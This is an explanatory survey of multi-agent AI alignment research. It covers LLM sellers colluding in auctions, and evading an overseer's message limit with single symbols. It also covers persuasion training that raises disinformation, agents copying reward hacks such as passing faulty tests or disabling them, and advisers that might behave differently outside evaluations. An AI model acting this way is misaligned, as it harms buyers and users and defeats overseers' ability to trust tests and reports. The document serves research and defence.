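In all three tables, the user's utility never fell below the theorem's bound. The worst equilibrium sometimes equaled the bound, but most equilibria were better. Adding a second adviser usually brought a large gain. The conference version of *Emergent Alignment via Competition* adds that competition does not always help when the hull condition fails. The simulated user followed the chosen adviser's recommendations, whereas the user in the theorems draws every possible inference from them.

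### Many users and one model

The original theorems cover a single user, or many users who all want the same thing. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a sequel by four of the five researchers, drops this restriction. It also allows providers to have different private information, but then the guarantee covers only advice based on what the relevant providers all know.

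If providers can give each user a different model, every user gets a guarantee like the earlier one, as long as the providers' aims meet a similar condition. If everyone has to use the same model, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose two users each face a question with 20 possible answers, and can choose one or abstain. Each gets 1 for the right answer, 0.1 for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, so without help both abstain. Provider 1 gets 0.25 if user 1 is right and 0.75 if user 2 abstains. Provider 2 gets the same payoffs with the users swapped.

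If both providers stay silent, each gets 0.75. A provider that publishes the answer informs both users and gets only 0.25, so silence is an equilibrium. It leaves each user with 0.1 when they could have had 1. With separate models, provider 1 gains by telling only user 1 and provider 2 by telling only user 2, so both users learn the answer.

When the researchers returned to OpinionQA with demographic groups as the users, the hardest groups to match had errors 5 to 20% above the average. Among the ideological groups, very conservative respondents were consistently the hardest to match. A market that serves the typical user well may therefore serve some people noticeably worse.

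### Agreements, hidden rules and changing models

In the example with separate models, the two providers end up with 0.25 each, but both would get 0.75 if they agreed to tell nobody. In an equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing its strategy alone, but providers may still gain by changing together, so the theorems do not apply if they can make and keep such an agreement. Language models acting as sellers have colluded in simulated markets. The drug example is safer from collusion because the advisers' average utility falls whenever patients do worse, so withholding information can't make all the advisers better off.

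The user also has to know how each adviser behaves. Collina and colleagues suggest that people learn this from experience. That is plausible for frequent questions but much less so for rare ones. If an adviser gives harmful advice in one case out of 10,000, an evaluation of 1,000 random cases has a 90% chance of missing it. An adviser that can recognise an evaluation could pass every test and behave differently afterwards.

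That would also break the assumption that advisers commit to their rules in advance. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption suits models with fixed weights better than agents that remember past sessions and change over time. Krishna and Morgan studied experts who make no such commitment and found that two experts never reveal everything in a single round of advice. Two experts with opposite biases may reveal everything if the decision maker lets them rebut each other.

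The theorems also assume that the advisers have reached an equilibrium, which can be very hard to compute even in simpler games, and that the user draws correct conclusions from what they say. The researchers call their analysis "highly stylized" and want to develop methods that don't depend on such implausible calculations.

### Whether markets select for good aims

Collina and colleagues' work is part of a wider dispute about whether markets can help align AI. In one online exchange, a critic argued that a market rewards whatever sells, and nothing in the market ensures that what sells is good rather than merely good in appearance. The reply was that people are the buyers, so they decide what sells. Some sellers might trick them, but if any reliable way of checking AI systems exists, buyers will pay for the information it provides, and AI systems will learn to expect this.

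According to the theorem about choosing one adviser, the user's choice selects for good advice only if the user can tell which adviser is best.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when users can't tell. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer. GPT-4o mini played the audience of 20 characters, who saw only the finished messages. Another model then checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other harmful content.

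Harmful content became more common in 18 of 20 comparisons. After one type of training, Qwen's posts won about 57.5% of contests against the untrained model's, but the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts were the exception, with disinformation falling after training. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, even though those pitches misrepresented products slightly more often (2.6% versus 2.3%). That increase is small, but it shows that an audience's preference is not a reliable sign of honesty.

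Competition between advisers does not protect other people, even when the user is perfectly informed. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers* gives the example of a bakery whose customers like the bread while its neighbours suffer from the noise. The theorems guarantee the user's utility regardless of what the user wants, so if a user wants help with something that harms others, competition will improve that help.

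The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* takes a third position, that current market incentives for AI are misaligned with human flourishing but a different kind of market could correct them. It proposes AI-enabled intermediaries that would represent many consumers, measure how those consumers fare and pay suppliers according to the benefit they deliver. The institute planned a trial with 200 people. An intermediary might notice harms that no single buyer could detect, but suppliers would compete to do well on whatever it measured.

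## Sellers and traders that collude

The guarantees for competing advisers no longer hold if the advisers can agree to stay silent. Markets have the same weakness, because traders can often earn more as a group by holding back than by competing. Collusion is coordination that benefits the agents but makes the result worse for the people relying on it. In experiments, both language models and much simpler programs have ended up with high profits that nobody told them to arrange, but it is harder than it seems to tell whether they colluded.

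### Sellers that can message one another

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) had five sellers and five buyers, all language models instructed to maximise profit, trade metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to any buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. At the end of each round, the software matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each price halfway between the matched bid and ask.

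In some sessions, each seller could also send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt included no suggested use for the messages. A separate model, GPT-4.1 mini, read each seller's private planning but not the messages, and scored the planning for coordination from 1 (none) to 4 (high).

A second experiment compared sellers running on GPT-4.1 with sellers running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a third put pressure on GPT-4.1 sellers that could send messages. The last column of the table is a rough estimate of the number of trades, calculated as the sellers' total profit divided by their average profit per lot. At most 150 trades were possible.

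| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' total profit | Trades (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| With messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| All GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
| Three GPT-4.1, two Claude | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |
| All Claude | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |
| With messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| With messages and urgency | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
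| With messages, an overseer and urgency | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |

Sellers that could talk scored significantly higher on coordination, and their asks grew more alike as the session went on. They received about $3 more per lot but seem to have sold far fewer lots, so their total profit was lower. There were only ten sessions of each kind, and the margins of error overlap for both price and profit. If the estimates are roughly right, most of the damage came from lost trades, which each wasted $20 of possible gains.

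In the second experiment, GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Claude sellers, which more readily lowered their asking prices to get a trade. Mixing the two models did not reliably prevent coordination, and the mixed group earned the most, although these differences are also within the margins of error.

Pressure had larger effects. The urgent message came from a fictional chief executive, who warned sellers that they would be "decommissioned" if they did not keep healthy profit margins. It raised the average price by almost $6. The overseer was another model, which scored the sellers' messages every round. The sellers knew about it and had been warned that they could lose their trading licence for colluding. If a score reached 4, the software limited all sellers' messages to five characters for the rest of the session. Some then sent a single symbol, such as a downward arrow, apparently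 to suggest lowering prices. The overseer reduced the average price by about $4, but made almost no difference when the sellers had also received the urgent message.

However, the urgent message is poor evidence of collusion. If five sellers each respond to it by protecting their margins, all five will ask high prices without coordinating. Agrawal and colleagues mention this possibility.

### What a high price proves

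Every price between the sellers' cost of $80 and the buyers' value of $100, including $96, is a competitive equilibrium, because at any of these prices five buyers each want one lot and five sellers each offer one. Agrawal and colleagues treated only the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price and anything above it as a sign of collusion.

Struski and colleagues object more generally that a price above the competitive level proves collusion only if the same models would have reached the competitive level without colluding. In their double auctions, GPT-5.4 mini's average price stayed above the equilibrium even though its traders could not send messages. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that sellers may signal a wish to cooperate by lowering their asks by one cent when trading has stalled. But traders in Struski and colleagues' markets normally haggled in one-cent steps, so a one-cent cut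 isn't enough to tell whether a seller is signaling or haggling as usual.

This objection changes what the sellers with messages should be compared with, but they may still have colluded. The best benchmark in Agrawal and colleagues' experiment is the average of $87.71 that the same model reached without messages, rather than $90. By that standard, messages clearly increased coordination in the sellers' planning, but their effect on prices is uncertain.

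### Making one seller cheat

A comparison of this kind can show that messages affect prices, but not what keeps prices high. Economists who study cartels look for punishment. Each member of a cartel could earn more by undercutting the others, so the cartel lasts only if the others would punish undercutting enough to make it unprofitable. Because members of a successful cartel don't undercut each other, its record rarely contains any punishment.

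Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, the best-known study of the subject. The resulting prices were 30 to 40% above the competitive level, according to Agrawal and colleagues. Fish and colleagues used the models' written plans and the correlation between a firm's price and its rival's previous price as evidence of punishment.

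*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) shows that the correlation can mislead. Tran and Yu told a model, gpt-oss-20b, to maximise only its current-period profit, which leaves it no reason to punish anyone. It still produced the same kind of correlation. Even a firm that only maximises its current profit will match about 30 to 40% of a rival's price cut.

Tran and Yu's own test copies a market in the middle of a run and forces one seller in the copy to cheat by cutting its price for a single period. Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the cheating seller has to charge 1.63. Both versions then continue with the same random draws, as far as the software allows, so any later difference comes from the cut. If the rival's next price is 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, the rival has fully matched the cut. Tran and Yu call the rival's response enforcement if it is stronger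 than a profit-maximising rival's would be and the cheating seller ends up losing money.

They also test whether high prices are strategic. Multiplying every sum of money by ten should not change a strategic seller's price relative to the competitive level, but it changed the relative prices of six of the seven prompted agents they tested this way. Those agents were probably responding to the numbers in the prompt rather than to the market.

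Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished a price cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Agents often wrote about price wars that they never started. These results support Struski and colleagues' caution about high prices, and the same caution applies to inferring agents' intentions from their plans.

High prices are weak evidence of whether sellers punish each other for undercutting. Tran and Yu trained two versions of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward. One version trained against a rival that copied its last price, and the other against a rival that kept undercutting it. Each version then played against a copy of itself. Both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In the first pair, a seller forced to cut its price by 10% gained because the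 other did not react. In the second, the other seller matched the cut, and the seller that made it lost money. This enforcement was weak. It appeared in four of nine training runs, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

Someone could settle the question for Agrawal and colleagues' auction in the same way, by copying a session, making one seller ask for much less, and seeing whether the others punished it more than they would if they cared only about the current round. A one-period test could miss a cartel that punishes only repeated cheating. Buyers pay the same high price whether the sellers are enforcing it or have misunderstood the market, so the distinction matters to them mainly because it affects the remedy.

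### Informed traders that hold back

Collusion among sellers prevents some beneficial trades and makes buyers pay more. When the colluding agents are traders with private information, it also makes the price a worse guide to the truth. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies this in a simulated market where a few informed traders know what an asset is worth and other traders place random orders, known as noise. A market maker sets the price from the total of these orders. It can't see the individual orders, so it can't tell informed ones from noise.

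An informed trader earns the difference between the asset's value and its price, but buying raises the price. Suppose an asset is usually worth $100, two traders know it is worth $112 today, and the price rises by $1 for every 1,000 shares that traders buy. The table leaves out the noise, which averages zero.

| Shares bought | Average price | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 each | $108.00 | $16,000 each |
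| 3,000 each | $106.00 | $18,000 each |
| 3,000 and 4,500 | $107.50 | $13,500 and $20,250 |

If each trader buys 4,000, neither can gain by changing only its own order, so this is the competitive outcome. Both earn more if each buys 3,000, because the price stays further from the true value. Each then has an incentive to buy 4,500 instead, which would raise its own profit and reduce the other's.

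The colluding traders profit from the error in the price. In the example, the price is on average $6 too low instead of $4. Noise also distorts it more. Dou and colleagues measure how informative prices are by dividing the variance of informed orders by the variance of noise orders. When informed orders fall from 8,000 shares to 6,000, this ratio falls to (6/8)², or 56% of its former level. A large total order is then more likely to come from noise, so a market maker or anyone else watching can learn less from it.

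### Two ways to learn restraint

Dou and colleagues' traders were programs that used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning, rather than language models. Each program kept an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible order in each situation. It usually picked the order with the highest estimate and sometimes tried a random one, though less often over time. The programs could not communicate, and they remembered only the last period's price and value. They still earned more than competitive profits in every kind of market tested, but for two different reasons.

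In markets with little noise, the informed traders learned a price-trigger strategy. They traded cautiously as long as the price stayed near its usual level for an asset of that value. If the price moved too far from that level, which suggested that someone had traded more aggressively, they all traded aggressively in the next period. This strategy also required many investors who bought when the price was below the asset's average value and sold when it was above, without trying to learn anything from the price. Without these investors, the informed traders had to hide their information so carefully that they could not infer enough from prices about what each had done.

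To check this explanation, the researchers forced one program to trade more for a single period. Its profit rose, but in the next period both programs traded aggressively and both earned less. With the last price in memory, two programs had earned about 10% more than competitive traders, roughly three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel could have made. When the researchers removed that price from the programs' memory, the extra profit disappeared.

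In noisy markets, the restraint came from a shared learning bias. Suppose a cautious order earns 10 on average and a bold one earns 12, and that a program updates its estimates by

$$\text{new estimate} = 0.9 \times \text{old estimate} + 0.1 \times \text{latest profit}$$

This example ignores later periods and assumes the estimates start out correct. If the bold order happens to lose 20, its estimate falls from 12 to 8.8. The program then switches to the cautious order, so the bold order's estimate stays too low unless the program tries that order again at random. If the bold order happens to earn 44 instead, its estimate rises to 15.2, but the program keeps placing it and later results bring the estimate back towards 12.

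Bold orders are more exposed to bad luck. If noise raises the price by $5, a trader loses $20,000 on 4,000 shares but only $15,000 on 3,000. All the programs therefore tend to abandon bold orders, and each benefits from the others' caution. When the researchers forced one of them to trade more in a noisy market, the other did not respond.

Tran and Yu found the same bias in their own trading market, where a program could have gained by trading more and its rival never reacted. The bias arose because the traders had all failed to learn in the same way, not because they had formed a cartel.

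Either kind of restraint would spoil a market that people use to find something out. But how much traders gain from restraint depends on how the market pays them. Suppose two traders know that an event will occur and are the only traders in a prediction market that uses Hanson's market maker, with a price of 0.50 and *b* equal to 100. Together they earn $69 if they move the price to 1 and $47 if they stop at 0.80, so they have no reason to agree to stop early unless they gain elsewhere from a wrong price.

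### A bloc that nobody organised

Market power is the ability of one participant or bloc to move the collective result alone. In the earlier prediction market example, optimists who believed 0.80 held 70% of the money, pessimists who believed 0.20 held the rest, and the price was 0.70. If the pessimists are a bloc and their share grows from 30% to 50%, the price falls to 0.50, the optimists' new share, even though nobody has learned anything about the event.

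With the more cautious traders that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed, the fall is smaller, from 0.62 to 0.50. To cause it, the bloc still needs more money but not better information.

A misaligned agent might buy such influence on purpose. Suppose the price in Hanson's market, with *b* at 100, is at the right probability of 0.70. An agent that pushes it down to 0.50 should expect to lose only about $8. Other traders can profit by pushing it back, but only if they know the price is too low and have money left.

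Traders can act as a bloc without knowing of one another. If fifty traders each have 1% of the money and all run on a model that underestimates the probability of an event, they affect the price as one trader with half the money would. Copies of one model often share mistakes in this way, and a regulator would find no agreement in their messages.

Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, make a similar point about AI agents that shop for people. The agents' mistakes need not distort prices if each agent has little influence and the mistakes are independent and average to zero. If the agents share a bias, prices may stop reflecting what people want. Dou and colleagues compare traders that rely on similar models to firms that form a cartel through a common supplier, whether or not anyone intends the coordination.

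Sharing a model can also help sellers enforce high prices. Tran and Yu's second version of Qwen3 sometimes did so when competing against a copy of itself, which could happen if rival firms deployed the same product.

### Remedies

A written ban on collusion is the simplest remedy, but it has worked poorly. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested one in a market where two firms repeatedly chose how much of several products to make. Such firms can collude by dividing the products between them, so that each faces little competition. Without any rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of 90 runs. Adding a ban to the prompt did not reliably reduce it.

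Enforced penalties worked much better, reducing severe collusion to 5.6%. In this third version, software looked for signs of collusion in the public market results, applied penalties from a published list and recorded each step in a log that nobody could alter. The software never changed the firms' decisions directly, so the improvement came from what the firms knew about the rules and penalties.

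Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three remedies in a version of Fish and colleagues' pricing game, with DeepSeek-V3.1 as the sellers. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Deducting the damages a colluding firm could expect to pay brought prices close to that level. Adding a competitor that set prices at random had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level. Garra calls the evidence preliminary, but both studies found that changing the incentives or the participants worked better than telling the models not to collude.

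Limiting communication is less dependable. In Agrawal and colleagues' auction, the overseer and the five-character limit lowered prices only when the sellers were not under urgent pressure. The experiment combined the limit with surveillance and a threat, so we can't tell from it what the limit achieved alone. Dou and colleagues' programs exchanged no messages, so banning messages would not have affected them.

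Position limits, which cap how much any one trader can hold, would reduce the power of a single rich trader. They would not affect fifty small traders with the same bias, and one owner might avoid them by opening fifty accounts. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulated a similar trick in a used-car market, where one dishonest seller controlled several of the twelve seller identities and replaced any whose reputation fell too low. With nine identities, the seller took 10 to 17% of revenue, depending on which model the buyers ran on. With six, instructing buyers to check listings more sceptically reduced the seller's share by about 30% but did not stop the fraud.

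Competition can also be too intense. In another of Karten and colleagues' markets, five firms sold the same product for 365 days. When the firms ran on Gemini 3 Flash, they undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 87% went bankrupt. With GPT-5.4, 67% did. The survivors then charged more than three times the unit cost. Firms running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 all survived in the same conditions and charged about 1.9 times the unit cost. They might have looked like a cartel to a regulator who considered only the price, and punishing them for it could have pushed them towards the losses that bankrupted the others.

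Penalties based on prices therefore require a good estimate of the price that competition would produce. Researchers can calculate this in a simulated market, but nobody running a prediction market knows the right price in advance. Tran and Yu's test avoids part of the problem because it measures how agents respond to cheating instead of how high the price is. But it requires a copy of the agents and a realistic replica of their market.

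If the test finds no punishment, better learning may be the right remedy. The trading programs that Tran and Yu studied had no agreement to penalize. They report that the programs' bias disappeared when each program also learned from what its other possible orders would have earned.

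## Panels with saboteurs and cheating that spreads

Colluding traders are after profit, and a misleading price is a side effect. A saboteur on a voting panel wants the wrong answer itself.

A panel of nine independent voters, each right 80% of the time, needs five correct votes to reach a correct verdict. The table shows the effect of replacing honest members with saboteurs, who always vote for the wrong answer.

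| Saboteurs among the nine | Correct votes needed from the honest members | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 of 9 | 98% |
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 94% |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 85% |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 66% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 33% |

With three saboteurs, the panel is already less reliable than one honest voter alone. As before, a larger panel helps only if the expected share of correct votes is above one half. For honest voters who are right with probability *p*, this means that the share of saboteurs, *f*, must satisfy

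$$f < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

If voters are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5% saboteurs. A panel of nine with three saboteurs is under that limit, so expanding it to 99 members with 33 saboteurs raises its accuracy to about 85%. Four saboteurs in nine exceeds the limit, and a panel of 99 with 44 saboteurs is right only about 2% of the time.

More accurate voters raise this limit, but never above one half. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) proves a similar limit for any method of ranking items from people's votes. If half the voters follow one ranking and half follow another, the ballots look the same whichever half is honest, so no method can reveal the true ranking.

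A careful saboteur would also be hard to spot. It could vote honestly on nearly every question and vote wrongly only on the few cases it targets. Its record would look normal, but the table would apply to those cases.

### The Byzantine generals

So far, someone trustworthy has counted the votes. If the agents count the votes themselves, a saboteur can also tell different members different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this problem for computer systems with faulty parts in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982). They imagined generals around a city, some of them traitors, who communicate only by messenger. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants. Loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow the one he sent.

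Three generals can't achieve this if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, but the second lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders. If the second lieutenant is lying, the commander is loyal and the first lieutenant must attack. The first lieutenant can't tell the two cases apart, and so has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, a loyal second lieutenant who heard "retreat" has to retreat. A treacherous commander can therefore make two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

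Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the others what order it received, then follows the majority of the three versions it has. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true versions and one false one. If the commander lies, the lieutenants all have the same three versions and reach the same decision. In general, coping with *m* traitors takes at least 3*m* + 1 generals, so fewer than a third may be traitors. This limit disappears if generals can sign their messages in a way nobody can forge, because a lieutenant can then no longer misreport an order.

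Nine reviewers could use this procedure to share their ballots, with each acting as commander for its own. Without signatures, they could cope with two saboteurs but not three. Within that limit, the procedure guarantees that every honest reviewer counts the same nine ballots. It doesn't make the ballots more accurate, so the majority would still be wrong 15% of the time, as in the table.

Lamport and colleagues did not try to define a bad plan, but argued that a few traitors can change a majority decision only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". This argument is reasonable for a choice between two defensible plans, but not for a question of fact. If seven honest reviewers split 4–3 in favour of the right verdict, two saboteurs can make it 5–4 for the wrong one.

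Majority voting in computers assumes that all working processors produce the same output from the same input, so nine working processors would always outvote four faulty ones. Honest language models make mistakes, and some make the same ones, so nine of them would have a much smaller margin over four saboteurs.

### Groups that fail to agree

Language models may not even reach agreement. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on any one of those numbers. In each round, every agent proposed a number, gave a reason and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

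Without any saboteurs, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models tested, and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B. Groups of four succeeded more often than groups of sixteen (46.6% versus 33.3%). Just telling Qwen3-14B agents that saboteurs might be present lowered their success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four saboteurs to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Even one saboteur sharply reduced the success rate. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely settled on an invalid number.

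That pattern partly reflects the saboteurs' instructions, which counted a missed deadline as a win and gave them no particular number to promote. Saboteurs told to promote a specific verdict might behave quite differently. The stopping rule also helped them, because with four saboteurs among twelve agents, the game continued unless all eight honest agents voted to stop.

The groups without saboteurs failed at a task that is easy to automate. Every agent saw the same proposals, so a program could have made them all adopt the lowest number from the first round. For a voting panel, it seems sensible to have ordinary software count the ballots rather than ask the agents to negotiate a result.

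### Filtering out hostile answers

A better rule for combining answers can limit the damage that saboteurs do in a discussion. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called *Self-Anchored Consensus*, in which each agent scores the answers it receives from other agents. The agent discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and then revises its answer using the rest. *F* is the largest number of unreliable agents that the designer expects any agent to be in contact with.

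In the hardest test, four honest agents running on GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries worked on competition mathematics problems. The adversaries gave wrong answers and claimed to be completely confident. After six rounds, the honest agents' majority answer was right on 93.3% of the problems. Under an earlier rule that trusted each agent's stated confidence, it was right on only 10%.

This is a large improvement over a bad rule, but the honest agents had solved every problem before the discussion began. A plain vote at that point would have been right every time, by four votes to three. The new method mostly limited harm that the discussion had caused. Discussion helped weaker agents more. On another set of mathematics problems, it raised a small Qwen model's accuracy from 43% to 60% in one set-up.

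The method also depends on how well agents score answers. Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of adversary, which repeated a weak model's answers. A saboteur that argued convincingly for a wrong answer might get past the filter.

Other rules are meant to make the scoring itself robust. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, Jo and Park (2025) combined evaluators' scores using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. Extreme scores shift this point less than they shift an average. In one worked example with eight honest evaluators, the right answer won against six hostile evaluators but lost against seven. Based on the scores in the paper, a plain average would have withstood five, one fewer than the geometric median.

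Tolerating a majority of saboteurs requires information from outside the vote. *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring* (Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2025) tested teams of two honest agents and three saboteurs. After each question, another model scored the team's answer, and the software adjusted each agent's weight according to its contribution. On grade-school mathematics, this raised one team's accuracy from 65% to 75.5%. The saboteurs kept injecting errors, which exposed them. A saboteur that answered well until it had earned a high weight would be harder to stop.

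### One accepted cheat

All these methods try to limit the influence of a given number of bad members, but honest members can also turn bad during the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how this happens in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

Each agent got a programming problem with a visible test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test. Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model used in most of the experiments, 7% cheated when they worked alone.

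Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of their earlier code. Software labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if not. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The label made a large difference, which suggests that agents took it as permission, but it was not the whole cause. When an AI reviewer read the code, it approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated. Those agents could also see in the record a method that worked, while every honest solution failed.

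Models differed widely in how often they cheated. In one experiment, 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated when the record showed no accepted cheat, and 86% did when it showed one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the rate rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw the previous code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread depends heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and other kinds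 of work may give agents less reason to cheat.

### When the number of bad members is not fixed

The one-third limit in the generals' problem applies when the number of traitors does not depend on what the other generals hear. If answers can spread between agents, the number of traitors at the start is a poor predictor of the number at the vote.

The panel of nine with one saboteur is right 94% of the time if the other eight vote independently. If they see the saboteur's answer first and each has a 44% chance of copying it, each of the eight is right only 0.56 × 0.8, or about 45%, of the time, and the majority is right about 26% of the time. The 44% comes from programming tasks and may not apply to other judgments, but even a much lower rate of copying would invalidate the original calculation.

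Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common. Suppose each agent reads *k* earlier programs that passed the tests, and a small share *x* of those programs are cheats. The agent sees one cheat with a probability of about *kx*, and then submits a cheat of its own with probability θ. Without seeing any cheats, it solves the problem honestly with probability *u*. Among the next batch of passing programs, the share of cheats is about *kx*θ/*u*, so each round multiplies the share by

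$$R = \frac{k\theta}{u}$$

If agents read five programs and copy a lone cheat 10% of the time, whether the cheat spreads depends on what share of the problems they can solve honestly. *R* is 0.63 when they can solve 80%, so the cheat dies out, but 1.67 when they can solve only 30%, so it spreads. Cheating therefore spreads most easily on hard problems, where people might most want help from a group.

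The susceptible models also differed from those in Vaid's experiments, so a model that resists one kind of cheat may copy another. After reading ten programs from an agent that had learned to disable the tests, Claude Opus 4.7 disabled them in 85% of its own submissions, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did.

Removing the saboteur later may not undo the damage. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, groups of 50 agents repeatedly chose between two opinions after seeing what everyone else had chosen. The chance that an agent picked the first opinion closely followed

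$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh[\beta(m+h)]\right)$$

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead as a share of the group, *h* is the model's own leaning and β is its tendency to conform. With β = 2 and *h* = 0.1, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 60% of the time. If 95% of the others hold the second opinion, it picks the first only 4% of the time, so a majority for the second opinion tends to persist.

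The researchers added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On some topics, the group kept the stubborn agents' opinion after they had left. In some cases, stubborn agents making up less than 10% of the group were enough to cause this. On other topics, the group soon returned to its old view. The agents saw no arguments or evidence, and conformity may be weaker on questions where an agent can check the answer.

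### Voting in isolation

The obvious precaution is to have each agent answer before it sees any other agent's work and to let software count the votes. This prevents copying, persuasion and endless negotiation. A saboteur then controls only its own vote, so calculations based on a fixed number of saboteurs apply again.

The agents also need to start without context from earlier problems. In one of Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, where they had nothing to copy, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

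Isolated agents can still go wrong for the same reason. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen another agent do so. A panel of nine isolated agents with those instructions could easily have a majority of cheats. Copies of one misaligned model could also all vote for the same wrong verdict without communicating.

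Isolated reviewers still read the work they are judging, and that work can mislead all of them at once. When Hu and colleagues passed programs along a chain of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, comments defending the cheat became more common and more persuasive. Most of the reviewer models accepted more cheats when shown that the code had passed the tests.

Even when honest agents work separately, they may not produce a better alternative to a cheating agent's work. In another of their experiments, one cheating agent and three honest ones each wrote a program separately, and a fifth agent used all four to write the final version. The final version almost never contained the cheat if an honest program had also passed the tests, but with some models the cheat often survived if none had.

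Isolation also has a drawback, because it blocks warnings from honest agents. When the record showed one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After a teammate posted a warning, only 12 did, and after two warnings, only 2. But in a similar experiment where the cheat was already labelled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Vaid therefore suggests delivering warnings to a team before the system accepts any work, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

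## Weak overseers judging stronger models

Whoever writes a hidden test has to know what a correct program does. The panels, puzzles and markets described so far also had an answer key, so researchers could tell whether a group was right. People who oversee models more capable than themselves often have no such key. The UK AI Security Institute lists this problem, known as scalable oversight, in its research agenda *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*. The problem arises in any task where a lack of expertise, money or time limits what people can evaluate.

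An overseer without an answer key can still compare agents' reports with one another, listen to their arguments, or ask another model to judge.

### Scoring one report against another

Peer prediction scores an agent's report by how well it helps to predict other agents' reports. Suppose two AI reviewers, A and B, check programs, half of which contain a hidden flaw. Each reviewer is right about 89% of the time, independently of the other, so their reports match on about 80% of the programs (0.887² + 0.113²). A third model, called the expert, predicts what B will report:

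1. Before seeing A's report, the expert gives a 50% chance that B will report a flaw.
2. A reports a flaw, and the expert raises that chance to 80%.
3. B does report a flaw, so A scores ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47.

In general,

$$\text{A's score} = \ln\frac{P(\text{B's report, given A's report})}{P(\text{B's report})}$$

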